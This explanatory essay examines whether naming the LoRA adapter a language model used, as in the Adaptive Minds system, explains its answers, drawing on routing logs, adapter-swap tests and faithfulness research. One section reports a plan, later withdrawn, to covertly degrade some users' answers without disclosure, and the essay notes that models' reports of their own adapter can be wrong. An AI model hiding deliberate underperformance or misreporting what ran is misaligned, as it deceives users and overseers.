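# Does showing which specialist adapter a language model chose explain why it behaved as it did?

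## What does a system show when it names the adapter it chose?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers who want one model to do well at several kinds of work often leave its original weights unchanged and train small add-ons, called adapters, each on data from one task or subject. A system can then keep one base model and a library of adapters, and select an adapter for each request. Some of these systems show the user the selected adapter's name, such as "medical" or "finance", along with the answer. Adaptive Minds, which describes one such system, says that this provides transparency. How much the name explains depends on what an adapter does inside the model and how the system selects one.

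### What an adapter adds to the base model

Most adapters of this kind use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the vector representing a token. Call one of them W. Ordinary fine-tuning would change every number in W. LoRA keeps W frozen and learns a correction to it:

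W' = W + αBA

Here A and B are two thin matrices, and α is a fixed number that sets the strength of the correction. Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, and the rank, the inner dimension that A and B share, is 16. Then A has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and B has 4096 rows and 16 columns. A reduces the 4096 numbers in an input vector x to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4096. The model scales the result by α and adds it to Wx, which the base model would compute without the adapter.

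W has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers. A and B have 65,536 each, so training the adapter adjusts only 131,072 numbers for this matrix, 1/128 as many as W has (about 0.8%).

The size is realistic. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of its Llama 3 family, the model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and vectors of 4096 numbers. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 research post by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts an adapter's trained numbers as the rank times the sum of the input and output sizes, added up over all the adapted matrices. Each Llama layer has seven matrices that developers commonly adapt, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. Their input and output sizes add up to 81,920. At rank 16, over 32 layers, that makes about 42 million trained numbers, roughly half a percent of the model.

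In practice α is a chosen constant divided by the rank. The *Adaptive Minds* project's Hugging Face page lists a constant of 32 and a rank of 16 for most of its published adapters, so the correction is twice BA.

A system can load an adapter, run it and report its name truthfully even when the adapter makes no visible difference to the text. The frozen weights take part in every computation, while the size of the adapter's correction, BAx, depends on the input. It is large for some vectors and may be close to zero for others. Hu and colleagues start training with B set to zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

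Their small size also makes a library of adapters practical. Hu and colleagues calculated that storing GPT-3 with 100 adapters would take about 354 gigabytes, including 350 for the model itself, while 100 full copies would take 35 terabytes. To change task, the software subtracts one BA from the weights and adds another. It can also keep the corrections separate from the weights, which, as Thinking Machines points out, lets a single server hold many adapters in memory and use them at the same time.

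### One request through Adaptive Minds

In such a system, a router selects the adapter. It can be a keyword rule, a prompt to the base model, or a small learned layer inside the network. Learned routers are standard in a mixture of experts, a network whose layers hold many sub-networks (the experts) and send each token through only a few of them. The router chooses again for each token at each such layer, so no single name could describe the selection. Adapter systems can also choose by token, as *MoLoRA* does with a learned router, so that a request like "write code to solve this equation" can draw on more than one specialist. Adaptive Minds chooses one adapter for the whole request, which is why a one-word label can describe its choice.

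In the first version, from October 2025, the base model does the routing. When a user types "What are the early signs of type 2 diabetes?", the software first builds a prompt containing the question, short descriptions of five domains (general knowledge, chemistry, finance, artificial intelligence and medicine) and an instruction to reply with only a domain name. The base model outputs "medical". Ordinary program code matches that word to an entry in its list and loads the medical adapter. The code also has a fallback rule for unusable replies and a system prompt for each domain. The base model then receives the question again, with the medical adapter attached, and generates the answer. The user sees the answer together with the adapter's name.

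The model selects an adapter in a first pass with weights W, then answers in a second pass with slightly different weights, W + αBA. The first pass outputs only a domain name, and the software never prompts the base model for a reason.

### What the designers claim for the name

The designers' claims about naming the adapter vary in strength. They write that it provides "transparency into how requests are directed" and improves "interpretability and user trust", but elsewhere they call it "a minimal form of routing transparency".

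When a system names the adapter it chose, the user learns where the request went, which is limited but useful information. Someone who asks about diabetes and sees "finance" has good reason to suspect a mistake before reading the answer. A system that blends its adapters into one set of weights doesn't give this warning.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, says that transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. By these definitions, naming the adapter provides transparency, but explainability and the larger claim of interpretability require more. It would be unfair to hold designers strictly to one agency's definitions, though, because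 usage in the field is loose. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing and lists a dozen or so competing terms for the properties an explanation might have.

A claim about "user trust" needs evidence from people. The designers acknowledge in the later version of their work that they scored everything automatically and ran no human evaluation, so the effect on trust remains a reasonable guess.

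The 2026 version of *Adaptive Minds* now treats adapters as tools that the base model can call, alongside external services and document search. It also adds a mode in which the model calls several adapters over several steps and reasons over what they return. The emphasis shifts from displaying the chosen adapter's name to keeping a record that someone can audit. The designers argue that because each selection is an explicit call, the system leaves a trace that is "observable and attributable". In the multi-step mode, the software stores, for each successful call, the model's written thought, the adapter it called, the sub-question it sent and the text that came back. The designers contrast this with methods that combine adapters' weights, where it is harder to recover what each adapter contributed.

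That comparison is fair, and auditability is easier to achieve than interpretability because it mainly requires a complete and correct log. An auditor can tie each intermediate text to the adapter that generated it, but the base model composes the final answer from those texts, so tracing a sentence in that answer to one adapter takes some inference. The designers still describe the framework as a whole as "interpretable".

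### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, worse than one that looks wrong.

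They also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how well people perform with it. In their fictional example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers, but the highlights would not show how the model decided. So even if a study found that adapter names raised users' trust or improved their decisions, that would not show that the names explain the answers.

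Recent work still draws this distinction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) discusses explanations that language models write for their own outputs, and cites findings that these explanations often persuade people even when the model's prediction is incorrect. Faithfulness is also hard to test. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

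This vocabulary fits an adapter's name awkwardly, because program code, not the answering model, produces the name after selecting the adapter. The name can be an entirely faithful report of that selection, with none of the invention that affects a model's account of itself. But a reader who takes it as an explanation of the answer can be misled. "Medical" is a very plausible label for an answer about diabetes, and it would look just as plausible if the base model had responded only to the word "diabetes" and ignored the rest of the question, or if the adapter had left the answer unchanged.

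Jacovi and Goldberg treat the statement that a system is interpretable by construction as a claim that someone has to verify, so a modular design doesn't by itself show that the adapter's name explains the model's behavior. They cite the example of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its input. Some researchers took attention weights as built-in explanations, and later studies cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, since almost any method fails on some inputs and a single counterexample settles little. An adapter's name may therefore explain the model's behavior better on some requests than on others.

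### Four questions behind one name

A user who sees the label "medical" could take it as the answer to any of four questions: which module ran, whether it affected the response, what it does, and why the system chose it. A module is any separable part that a system can select.

A log can show which adapter ran if it records a specific enough name. A domain word such as "medical" or "math" often isn't specific enough. The project's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 124 adapters for several base models. Four of the 27 for Llama 3.1 8B have "medical" in their names, and five of the 49 for Qwen3.5-9B have "math". Anyone who wants to reproduce an answer needs the exact adapter file and its base model.

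The base model can answer many questions about diabetes without an adapter, so naming the adapter doesn't show that it affected the answer. To test whether it did, one would have to send the same request with no adapter, or with a different one (an adapter swap), keep everything else fixed, and see whether the answer changes. The designers' accuracy tests found large gains on some tasks and almost none on others, so the named adapter may have determined the answer or contributed almost nothing to it.

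An adapter's name usually reflects what its makers intended or which data they used, while what it does depends on how it behaves over many requests. Training on medical questions and answers might teach the model some medicine, or it might mostly teach the length, tone and layout of the answers in that dataset. The adapter would be called "medical" in either case, so the name doesn't show which of these the model learned.

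The base model chose the medical adapter before that adapter was in place. The system's design offers one explanation for the choice. The prompt asks for a suitable domain, and medicine suits a question about diabetes. This explanation is true and may be all that many users want. It also has some support from NIST's definition, which ties interpretability to the purposes for which people designed a system. A causal explanation would identify what in the request, or in the wording and order of the five descriptions, led the base model to output "medical" and not "general". Only the cause would allow someone to predict whether the model would make the same choice if the question were rephrased or a sixth domain were added to the list. In the first version of Adaptive Minds, the routing reply contains no reason to check against that cause. If a user asks for one afterwards, the system generates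 it in a new pass through the network.

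## What does a record of the chosen adapter establish?

Which adapter ran should be the easiest of these questions to answer, because the software has to attach an adapter before the model can use it. How reliable the answer is depends on the source of the displayed name. An interface could take the name from the software's log, the router's one-word output, or a later statement in the model's output about which expert it used. All three might read "medical", but each can be wrong for a different reason.

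### The log, the router's reply and the model's own account

Program code writes the log, ideally when it attaches the adapter, but the entry can still contain ordinary software errors. *Adaptive Minds* describes two ways of running its adapters. In one, the program attaches the adapter itself. In the other, a separate server holds the whole library, and the program asks for an adapter by name in its request. A log that copies the name from the request records which adapter the program asked for, and would not show a mistake on the server.

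An adapter's weights can also change while its name stays the same. The designers built a pipeline that trains new adapters on demand and adds each one to the library through a symbolic link, a file name that points to another file. It produced an adapter for electrical drawings from 66 web addresses in about 21 minutes. If someone retrains that adapter and redirects the link, log entries from before and after the change will look identical. To prevent this, the log can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents.

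When the router is a language model, its reply is generated text. The reply shows what the base model output in the routing pass, but the software may not be able to act on it. The model might name a domain that isn't on the list, or put a valid name in a sentence that the code can't parse.

When a model reports which adapter it used, it generates that report after the answer, in a further pass through the network. If the software has put the adapter's name into the prompt, the model can copy it, and the report is about as reliable as the log. Otherwise the report has to be based on the conversation, unless the model can detect the adapter's effect on its own processing, which is a separate empirical question. A report based on an answer full of medical terms is likely to be "I used the medical expert" whichever adapter ran.

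Suppose the router outputs "cardiology" for a question about heart disease, but the library has no such adapter, so the code falls back to the general one. Only the log then identifies the adapter that ran, because a correct entry is "general", while the router's output is "cardiology" and the model may well answer "medical" if asked which adapter it used.

### Fallbacks and bundled prompts

The first version of *Adaptive Minds* handles an invalid choice this way, with "General" as the default. So when a user sees the label "general", either the base model picked that domain or it gave an unusable reply and the code picked it. Counting these labels will overstate how often the model picked "general", unless the log also keeps the raw reply so the defaults can be excluded.

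In the later version, the designers describe the deployed router as a heuristic with a language-model fallback. The router first applies a hand-written rule, which presumably looks for the trigger keywords that the designers list for their adapters. The base model chooses only when the rule doesn't settle the matter. If a user asks the system to "redact" a letter and the rule selects the privacy adapter, it would be false to tell the user that the model chose it. Anyone who wants to know why an adapter was chosen can read the rule in the code, but if the model made the choice, they have to run experiments to find out what caused it.

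Other parts of the system also affect which adapters run. The software first chooses between a single adapter and the multi-step mode by measuring the base model's uncertainty over the first 16 tokens it would output. The measure is average entropy, which is zero when the model is sure of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. Below 0.8 the system uses a single adapter, and above 1.5 it uses the multi-step mode. In between, it starts with one adapter, and the base model can switch to the multi-step mode. In that mode, a checker rates each adapter's output. If it judges an output unfaithful or gives it a confidence below 0.4, the software inserts a hint to try a different route. So an adapter may run partly because the entropy crossed a threshold or because the checker rated the previous adapter's output poorly. A log can include the entropy and the checker's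 verdict, which are missing if the system displays only the adapter's name.

A name like "medical" also covers more than weights, because each domain comes with its own system prompt, the instructions the model reads before the user's question. In the later version, calling an adapter activates its weights and also builds a prompt from that adapter's template. If the system's medical answers always advise seeing a doctor, the cause could be a line in the template, and the base model might give the same advice with that line and no adapter. Someone could also change the medical answers by editing the template without touching the adapter file, so reproducing an answer also requires the version of the prompt.

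### Systems with no single name to show

Many designs, unlike Adaptive Minds in its single-adapter mode, make thousands of selections for one request or blend adapters. For these designs, a record naming only one adapter would be wrong or at best a summary.

In *MoLoRA*, a small learned network scores every loaded adapter for each token, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The model then multiplies each of these adapters' corrections by its weight w and adds them to the base model's output:

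Σ wⱼBⱼAⱼx

The sum runs over the k adapters that the router kept. With k = 2, the router chooses a pair of adapters 300 times for an answer of 300 tokens, with separate weights each time. The software could report the adapter with the largest total weight. But for a request that needs both mathematics and code, the two adapters might have nearly equal totals, which wouldn't show which one handled which part. A complete log is possible, but it would be a long table.

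*MoLoRA* also describes a simpler mode for models that keep text and image tokens in separate ranges of their vocabulary. In this mode, a token's number determines its adapter, so anyone who has the tokens and the ranges can work out which adapter handled each token without a log.

Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, blend adapters for each input. They trained 260 adapters for each of three base models. When a request arrives, the software makes one trial pass with all 260 attached and measures how strongly each responds at the last token in the last layer, for example by the length of the vector that the adapter would add. It then keeps the 20 highest scorers and weights each by its share of their combined score. If one adapter scores twice as high as each of the other 19, its weight is 2/21, or about 9.5%. Showing the user only that adapter's name would leave out more than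 nine tenths of the blend. The weights also don't measure each adapter's share of the effect, because the adapters' corrections differ in size.

Blending several adapters can work better than choosing one. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on tasks whose matching adapter they had removed from the library. They scored each result as a percentage of what the missing adapter achieved. With Llama 2 7B, their system reached 81.8% when it used only the best match and 88.4% when it blended three adapters. With the 13B model, the figures were 78.3% and 86.8%. Developers therefore have a good reason to blend adapters and give up having a single name to record, at least for requests that no adapter in the library fits.

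Their system could also show a user either the name of the task or the name of the adapter, and the two may differ. It first matches the request to known tasks, then for each task uses the adapter that scored best on a small test set. In one experiment it drew on 1,567 public adapters without any information about their training data.

### What a good record makes possible

When the software runs adapters separately and logs each one, developers can trace a fault to a component. *Adaptive Minds* reports such a fault on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 33.8% correctly on its own but only 13.1% when a router sent each question to an adapter. The routing results showed that 168 of the questions had gone to an adapter trained on long written-out reasoning. The researchers considered these choices sensible, but the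 adapter tended to produce several paragraphs where the automatic scorer required a boxed letter. In the multi-step mode, where the base model writes the final answer, accuracy recovered to 32.5% on 80 questions. The record showed which adapter to examine, but the researchers also had to read its outputs to diagnose the problem.

If an operator finds that an adapter is bad, perhaps because its training data contained errors, a record also lets them list every request that used it, warn the people affected and rerun those requests without it. Adaptive Minds lets operators remove an adapter without retraining the router. An auditor can search the log for an outdated legal adapter's hash to check whether a lender's system ever used it. None of this requires an explanation of how the adapter works or why the router selected it.

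Merging adapters into one set of weights makes this kind of tracing much harder. Dhasade and colleagues give the formula for LoRAHub, an earlier method that adds up the A matrices and the B matrices separately and then multiplies the two sums. With two adapters, the combined correction is

(w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) = w₁²B₁A₁ + w₂²B₂A₂ + w₁w₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The first two terms on the right are scaled versions of the original adapters. The last term applies one adapter's A and then the other's B to the input, a combination that is in neither adapter and that nobody trained separately. Removing a bad adapter requires rebuilding the merge from the original files and the weights w₁ and w₂, so someone must have kept them.

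Blends like those in *LoRA on the Go* fall between these cases. At any one layer, the software can compute each adapter's correction separately. But the next layer receives only the sum and transforms it, so a log of the blending weights isn't enough to work out how much each adapter contributed to the final answer.

### What assistants tell users when they switch models

The same question of disclosure arises when a consumer assistant sends a request to a different model. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that detect requests in risky areas. The assistant openly passed flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to a less capable model. For work on building frontier AI models, Anthropic initially chose to hide the intervention. Willison (2026) preserves the original passage from the company's documentation, which states that these safeguards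 would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Instead, the software would weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's hidden states), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

A user who saw the name "Fable 5" on such an answer would have known which model ran, but not that a different prompt or an extra set of weights had made the answer worse. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected strongly. The day after the release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had apologized and agreed to make the safeguards visible.

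According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the apps now show a notice when they switch models and label the response with the model that answered. Users can also turn automatic switching off. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a more detailed record for developers who opt in to automatic fallback. It names the model that produced the returned message, marks where one model took over from another, and lists every attempt.

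Developers need the list of attempts because any single model name can mislead. When the classifier stops a streamed answer midway, the developer first receives the name of the requested model, even though another model finishes the text. After a switch, the system may also send later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no handover marker because no model declined them, so a developer has to check the list of attempts to see what happened.

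A benchmark score can combine the work of different models in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a score of 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, but in 20.9% of the trials a safeguard stopped Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8 finished the work. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but not these safeguards, scored 88%.

Anthropic's record also includes a reason for the switch, a category such as "cyber", although it can be empty. This is more informative than an adapter's name, but it doesn't identify what in the request triggered the classifier. Harmless security work can trigger it, and so can text the user never typed, such as text in a file or a search result.

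In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that moves sensitive or emotional messages in ChatGPT to other models. The Decoder reported that users got no notification. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as writing that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." OpenAI still says in its help pages that ChatGPT can switch models automatically for safety.

Disclosure on request relies on a self-report, which is accurate if the software gives the model the right name to repeat. Even an accurate answer could mislead the user about which model wrote the previous reply. Turley explained that the router works message by message, and the user's question is a new message, so the router may send it to a different model.

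## Did the chosen adapter change the answer?

Even a perfect log can't show whether the adapter changed the answer, because it doesn't include the answer the system would have given with another adapter or with none. Getting that answer requires an adapter swap.

### The same request with a different adapter

Let Y(a, x, u) be the text that a system generates for prompt x with adapter a. A model outputs only probabilities for the next token, and the software usually picks one with the help of random numbers. The term u stands for those numbers. The effect of choosing adapter a over adapter b on this request is the contrast between

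Y(a, x, u) and Y(b, x, u)

The prompt x includes the system prompt. Adaptive Minds gives each domain its own system prompt, so swapping both the adapter and the system prompt would measure their joint effect.

The alternative b can be another adapter or no adapter, and the result may depend on which. Suppose every adapter in a library teaches the model to end its answer with a boxed letter, which a scoring program requires and the base model rarely does. Using any of the adapters would then raise the score a great deal, but it would matter very little which one the router chose.

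*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) sets out this kind of contrast for whole models. It compares do(M = m) with do(M = m'), where "do" means the experimenter sets the model. Old logs can't replace this step. The medical adapter's past answers differ from the finance adapter's partly because the router sent them different questions.

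To keep u the same, they give both models the same random seed. Two identical models then generate identical text, and neither can score higher through luck. In their experiments, this cut the number of samples needed for a reliable comparison by up to 75%. They expect it to help when the models are similar, such as fine-tuned versions of one base model, which describes the adapters in a library. A shared seed doesn't remove luck entirely, because once the two answers differ by a single token, every later token is generated from a different context, and the small difference can grow into a different answer.

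### Subtracting the noise

Without a shared seed, two answers can differ even when the same adapter generated both. For example, a model might answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time with adapter a and 60% of the time with adapter b. A run with adapter a and a run with adapter b will then disagree 44% of the time. But two runs with adapter a will disagree 32% of the time, and two runs with adapter b 48%, an average of 40%, so switching adapters accounts for only the remaining 4 percentage points.

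Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, turn this subtraction into a general measure:

excess disagreement = disagreement between the two states − average disagreement within each state

This method requires at least two runs in each state. Ning and Li applied it to a question-answering system whose search index had grown while the model and prompt stayed the same, but the same formula works for two adapters. When a judge model compared the meaning of the answers to 400 questions, answers from before and after the change disagreed 21.1% of the time. Repeated answers from an unchanged system disagreed 10.9% of the time, so about half of the apparent change was noise. Comparing exact wording produced much more noise, with 81.2% of pairs differing across the change and 74.8% differing without any change. The result is the difference between two rates of disagreement, not the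 share of questions whose answer changed.

*Adaptive Minds* avoided random draws by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. A single greedy run can still mislead, because a tiny effect can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable, while a large shift in probability may leave the top token the same. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on about 2,000 exam questions, running each question ten times per model with random sampling. Single greedy runs missed 42% of the questions on which accuracy had reliably changed, and a quarter of the questions they flagged as changed had not reliably changed.

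A test also contains only some of the questions that it could have contained, and repeating the runs doesn't fix that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise, as distinct from the prediction noise of random answers. For two models that answer the same N questions once each, with accuracy near p, Wang gives a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference:

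√(p(1 − p)/N)

A difference has to be about twice the standard error to pass the usual test of statistical significance. At 75% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the difference has to be about 3.8 points.

### Large effects and negligible ones

The 2026 version of *Adaptive Minds* contains results at both extremes. All the figures below are accuracies.

| Test | Base model | Comparison | Chosen adapter or router |
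|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database queries | Qwen2.5-7B | No adapter: 12.3% | SQL adapter: 41.7% |
| LEDGAR (labelling contract clauses) | Qwen2.5-7B | No adapter: 0% | Legal adapter: 84.0% |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | Qwen3.5-9B | No adapter: 33.3% | Whole system: 74.0% |
| FinBench (finance) | Qwen3.5-9B | No adapter: 66.0% | Finance adapter: 70.0% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | Qwen3.5-9B | Finance adapter: 75.4% | Medical adapter: 75.0% |
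| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Qwen3.5-9B | No adapter: 28.8% | Router's choice: 28.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Qwen2.5-7B | No adapter: 33.8% | Router's choice: 13.1% |

The SQL adapter more than tripled the base model's score, a gain of 29 points that is unlikely to be luck. The designers compared a specialist with the base model on nine kinds of task, including SQL and LEDGAR, and the gains ranged from 4.6 to 84.0 points.

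In the table's cleanest comparison, several adapters on one base model answered the same 500 MedQA questions. The medical adapter got 375 right, while the finance and general adapters each got 377. That difference is far below the threshold from Wang's rule, so there is no sign that choosing the medical adapter helped, though the test could have missed a real difference of two or three percentage points in either direction. On FinBench, the finance adapter did come first, but it beat the base model by only six answers out of 150. That is a lead of 4 percentage points, and the threshold under the same rule is about 7.6.

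The LegalBench result is harder to interpret because the designers compared the base model with their whole system of 30 adapters, including its router and prompts. They credit the legal adapter with closing the gap, which is plausible, but they didn't isolate its effect in this test. They also warn that some gains may have occurred because the adapters were trained on similar material.

The choice of baseline also matters. The base model scored the 33.3% with a generous limit on answer length, and 0.0% with a strict one. On MedQA, the longer limit alone raised the base model from 28.4% to 69.6%, and the whole system reached 70.6%. Comparing the system only with the strict baseline would credit the adapters with a gain of 42 points, although 41 of them came from letting the base model write more. The paper reports results for both limits.

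Lee and colleagues found a similar spread when their system used only the top-scoring adapter for each input. Compared with the base model, this raised the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 27.3 to 43.3, made almost no difference on questions that the model answers from memory (40.4 and 40.2), and lowered the score for turning structured data into text from 46.4 to 40.7.

### What kind of difference an adapter makes

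The largest gain in the table, 84 points on LEDGAR, comes mostly from a change in answer format. LEDGAR divides contract clauses into 100 types, numbered from 0 to 99, and the scorer accepts only the correct number. None of the base model's answers had the required form. For a clause about an employee's duties, where the correct label was 35, the base model answered "E1", a code of its own, and the legal adapter answered "35". For a clause on representations and warranties, the base model answered "R-WRepWarranty", which describes the clause quite well but scores zero because the expected label was 98.

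The designers explain this themselves and call the gain "format acquisition". They suspect the same of other tasks on which the base model scored zero. They also say the base model already had the related ability, but their examples only partly support this. Someone who can recognize a warranty clause still has to learn that its number is 98, and may confuse it with similar types among the other 99. A simple check would be to put the full list of numbers and clause types into the base model's prompt. If its score rose to about 84%, the adapter would have added little beyond the list.

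*LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) found the same pattern in a university engineering course. It measured whether answers had the same parts as the course's reference answers. With LoRA fine-tuning, the share of answers with a "Solution" and a "Method" part rose from near zero to 100%. These measures didn't cover whether the reasoning was correct, and a fine-tuned model could write a derivation that looked complete but contained an algebra mistake.

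Format can also make a good adapter look harmful. Routing lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA Diamond by 20.7 points to 13.1%, probably because the scorer couldn't read some of the answers. Guessing among the four options would earn about 25%, and ignorance alone wouldn't normally push a model so far below that. With Qwen3.5-9B, the router's choices did not change the score, and a biology adapter answered two more questions correctly than the base model did.

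Adapters can also change the length of an answer. In the first version of Adaptive Minds, the system averaged 3.5 seconds per query on 20 test queries, compared with 10.8 seconds for the base model without adapters. The designers explain that the adapters' answers usually stopped after 100 to 400 tokens, while the base model often wrote until it reached the limit. Shorter answers may be the effect users notice most, but a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure it.

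How much a change of format matters depends on how the answer is used. A program that files contracts by LEDGAR number can use "35" but not "E1", so the adapter determines whether the answer works. A lawyer reading the answer might learn as much from "R-WRepWarranty" as from "98", or more. The adapter changed the answer in both cases. But the lawyer could easily take the label "legal" to mean that the system had used additional legal knowledge, and the LEDGAR result gives little support for that.

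Adapters can also add an ability that the base model lacks. Ge (2026) showed this in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, using adapters for two invented computer languages.

### Adapters outside their own domain

A swap can also show that a different adapter would have done better. *Adaptive Minds* tested some specialists on tasks outside their domains, and the Bash adapter, trained to write shell commands, beat the regex adapter at writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The two subjects overlap, since common shell commands such as grep and sed take regular expressions as input. But the Bash adapter trained on example answers for several hundred steps, while the regex adapter had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward for patterns that worked. The result might therefore reflect the training method more than the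 overlap.

For a request that asks for a regular expression, an adapter whose name suggests a different job would on average have given the user a better pattern than the regex adapter. "Regex" is still the obvious choice, and a log that records it would be correct. The regex adapter may also have improved on the base model. The project's Hugging Face collection includes Bash and regex adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, so outsiders can test this swap.

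Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, subtracts the base model's score from the adapter's. The difference is called the target gain on the task the adapter is named for, and the off-target gain on any other task. In Zou's most extreme example, an adapter trained to follow instructions raised the score on a set of numerical problems from 13.3% to 63.2%, an off-target gain of 49.9 points. On a strict test of following instructions, it lowered the score from 25.0% to 14.3%, a target gain of −10.7 points. Zou suggests that the training may have made the form of the answers more regular, which would help with the numerical problems, but did not test this.

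Zou also trained adapters repeatedly with different random seeds. For one model and one set of training options, the off-target gain exceeded the target gain by an average of 51 points over five seeds, with a spread of about 18 points. Each Adaptive Minds figure comes from a single seed, so retraining the Bash and regex adapters in the same way on the same data, but with another seed, might reverse their ranking.

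### Averages and single answers

An average test score doesn't show a user whether the adapter changed a particular answer, and it can hide many changes in individual answers. On MedQA, the medical adapter answered 375 of 500 questions correctly and the finance adapter 377. The two could have disagreed on as few as 2 questions or as many as 248, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out. The published totals don't show which figure is closer.

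Evidence from other kinds of change suggests that it is normal for some gains and losses to cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 evaluations of models that developers had shrunk to save memory. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in half of those, at least 7.2% of the questions had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right. In Ning and Li's study of the larger search index, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, although 40 of the 400 questions changed from one consistent answer to another. Cacioli found that 11.0% of questions reliably improved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 10.3% reliably got worse, for a net gain of 1.6 points. These figures show that an average can hide many changed answers, but they don't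 predict how many MedQA answers changed, because compressing a model or replacing it with a new version may well change more answers than swapping one small adapter for another.

Conversely, a large average effect doesn't mean that the adapter changed the result on every question. The SQL adapter raised accuracy from 12.3% to 41.7%. Even if the model answered no question correctly both with and without the adapter, the two groups of correct answers add up to only 54% of the test. The adapter therefore made no difference to whether the answer was right on at least 46% of the questions. Seeing the label "SQL" on a correct answer isn't enough to conclude that the adapter made it correct.

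Lee and colleagues also ran a small test on MedQA, swapping between adapters for medicine, mathematics and creative writing. The medical adapter scored 63.1%, the writing adapter 0.6%, and the mathematics adapter and base model 0.5% each. Scores so close to zero on a multiple-choice exam again suggest that the answers had the wrong form, but the choice of adapter still changed the results. In Adaptive Minds, the finance adapter did just as well as the medical one on questions from the same exam. Both systems could truthfully display "medical" beside an answer about diabetes, and a user could not tell from the label whether another adapter would have given the same answer.

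## Does a module do what its name says?

Swapping adapters can show that the medical adapter changed an answer, but a user who sees the label "medical" will probably assume, more broadly, that the adapter supplies medical knowledge. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption most directly on networks whose modules each have a name and a defined job.

### Modules that find, filter and count

A neural module network answers a question by running a short program in which each step is a small neural network. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, studied networks that look at a pair of images and judge whether a sentence describes them correctly. For "all the dogs are black", the program is

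equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The find module should mark every dog, filter should keep only the black ones, and count should return how many there are. If the two counts match, the sentence is true. Developers can inspect each module's output, so they should be able to trace a wrong answer to the step that failed.

However, training usually rewards only the final "true" or "false", so nothing makes each module do only its own job. In one example with two dogs, one not black, the network correctly answered "false" even though the find module had missed a dog. The network had merged finding and filtering into one module. Anyone reading the program would have believed that find marks all the dogs.

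This can happen because the vector for a word also carries information about the words around it. In "red car", the vector for "car" may already encode "red", so find can select only the red cars, and filter then has nothing to remove. In another case, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas weren't eating.

To measure how well modules did their intended jobs, the researchers had experts draw the correct boxes for each step on 536 examples. They then computed the precision P, the share of a module's boxes that matched an expert's box, and the recall R, the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The usual way to combine the two is

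F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only when both are high. The researchers call the property that this measures module-wise faithfulness. They gave the networks correct programs, so mistakes in planning the steps couldn't lower the score. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only among boxes that an object detector had proposed.

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
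|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted count module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted count, with find and filter pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
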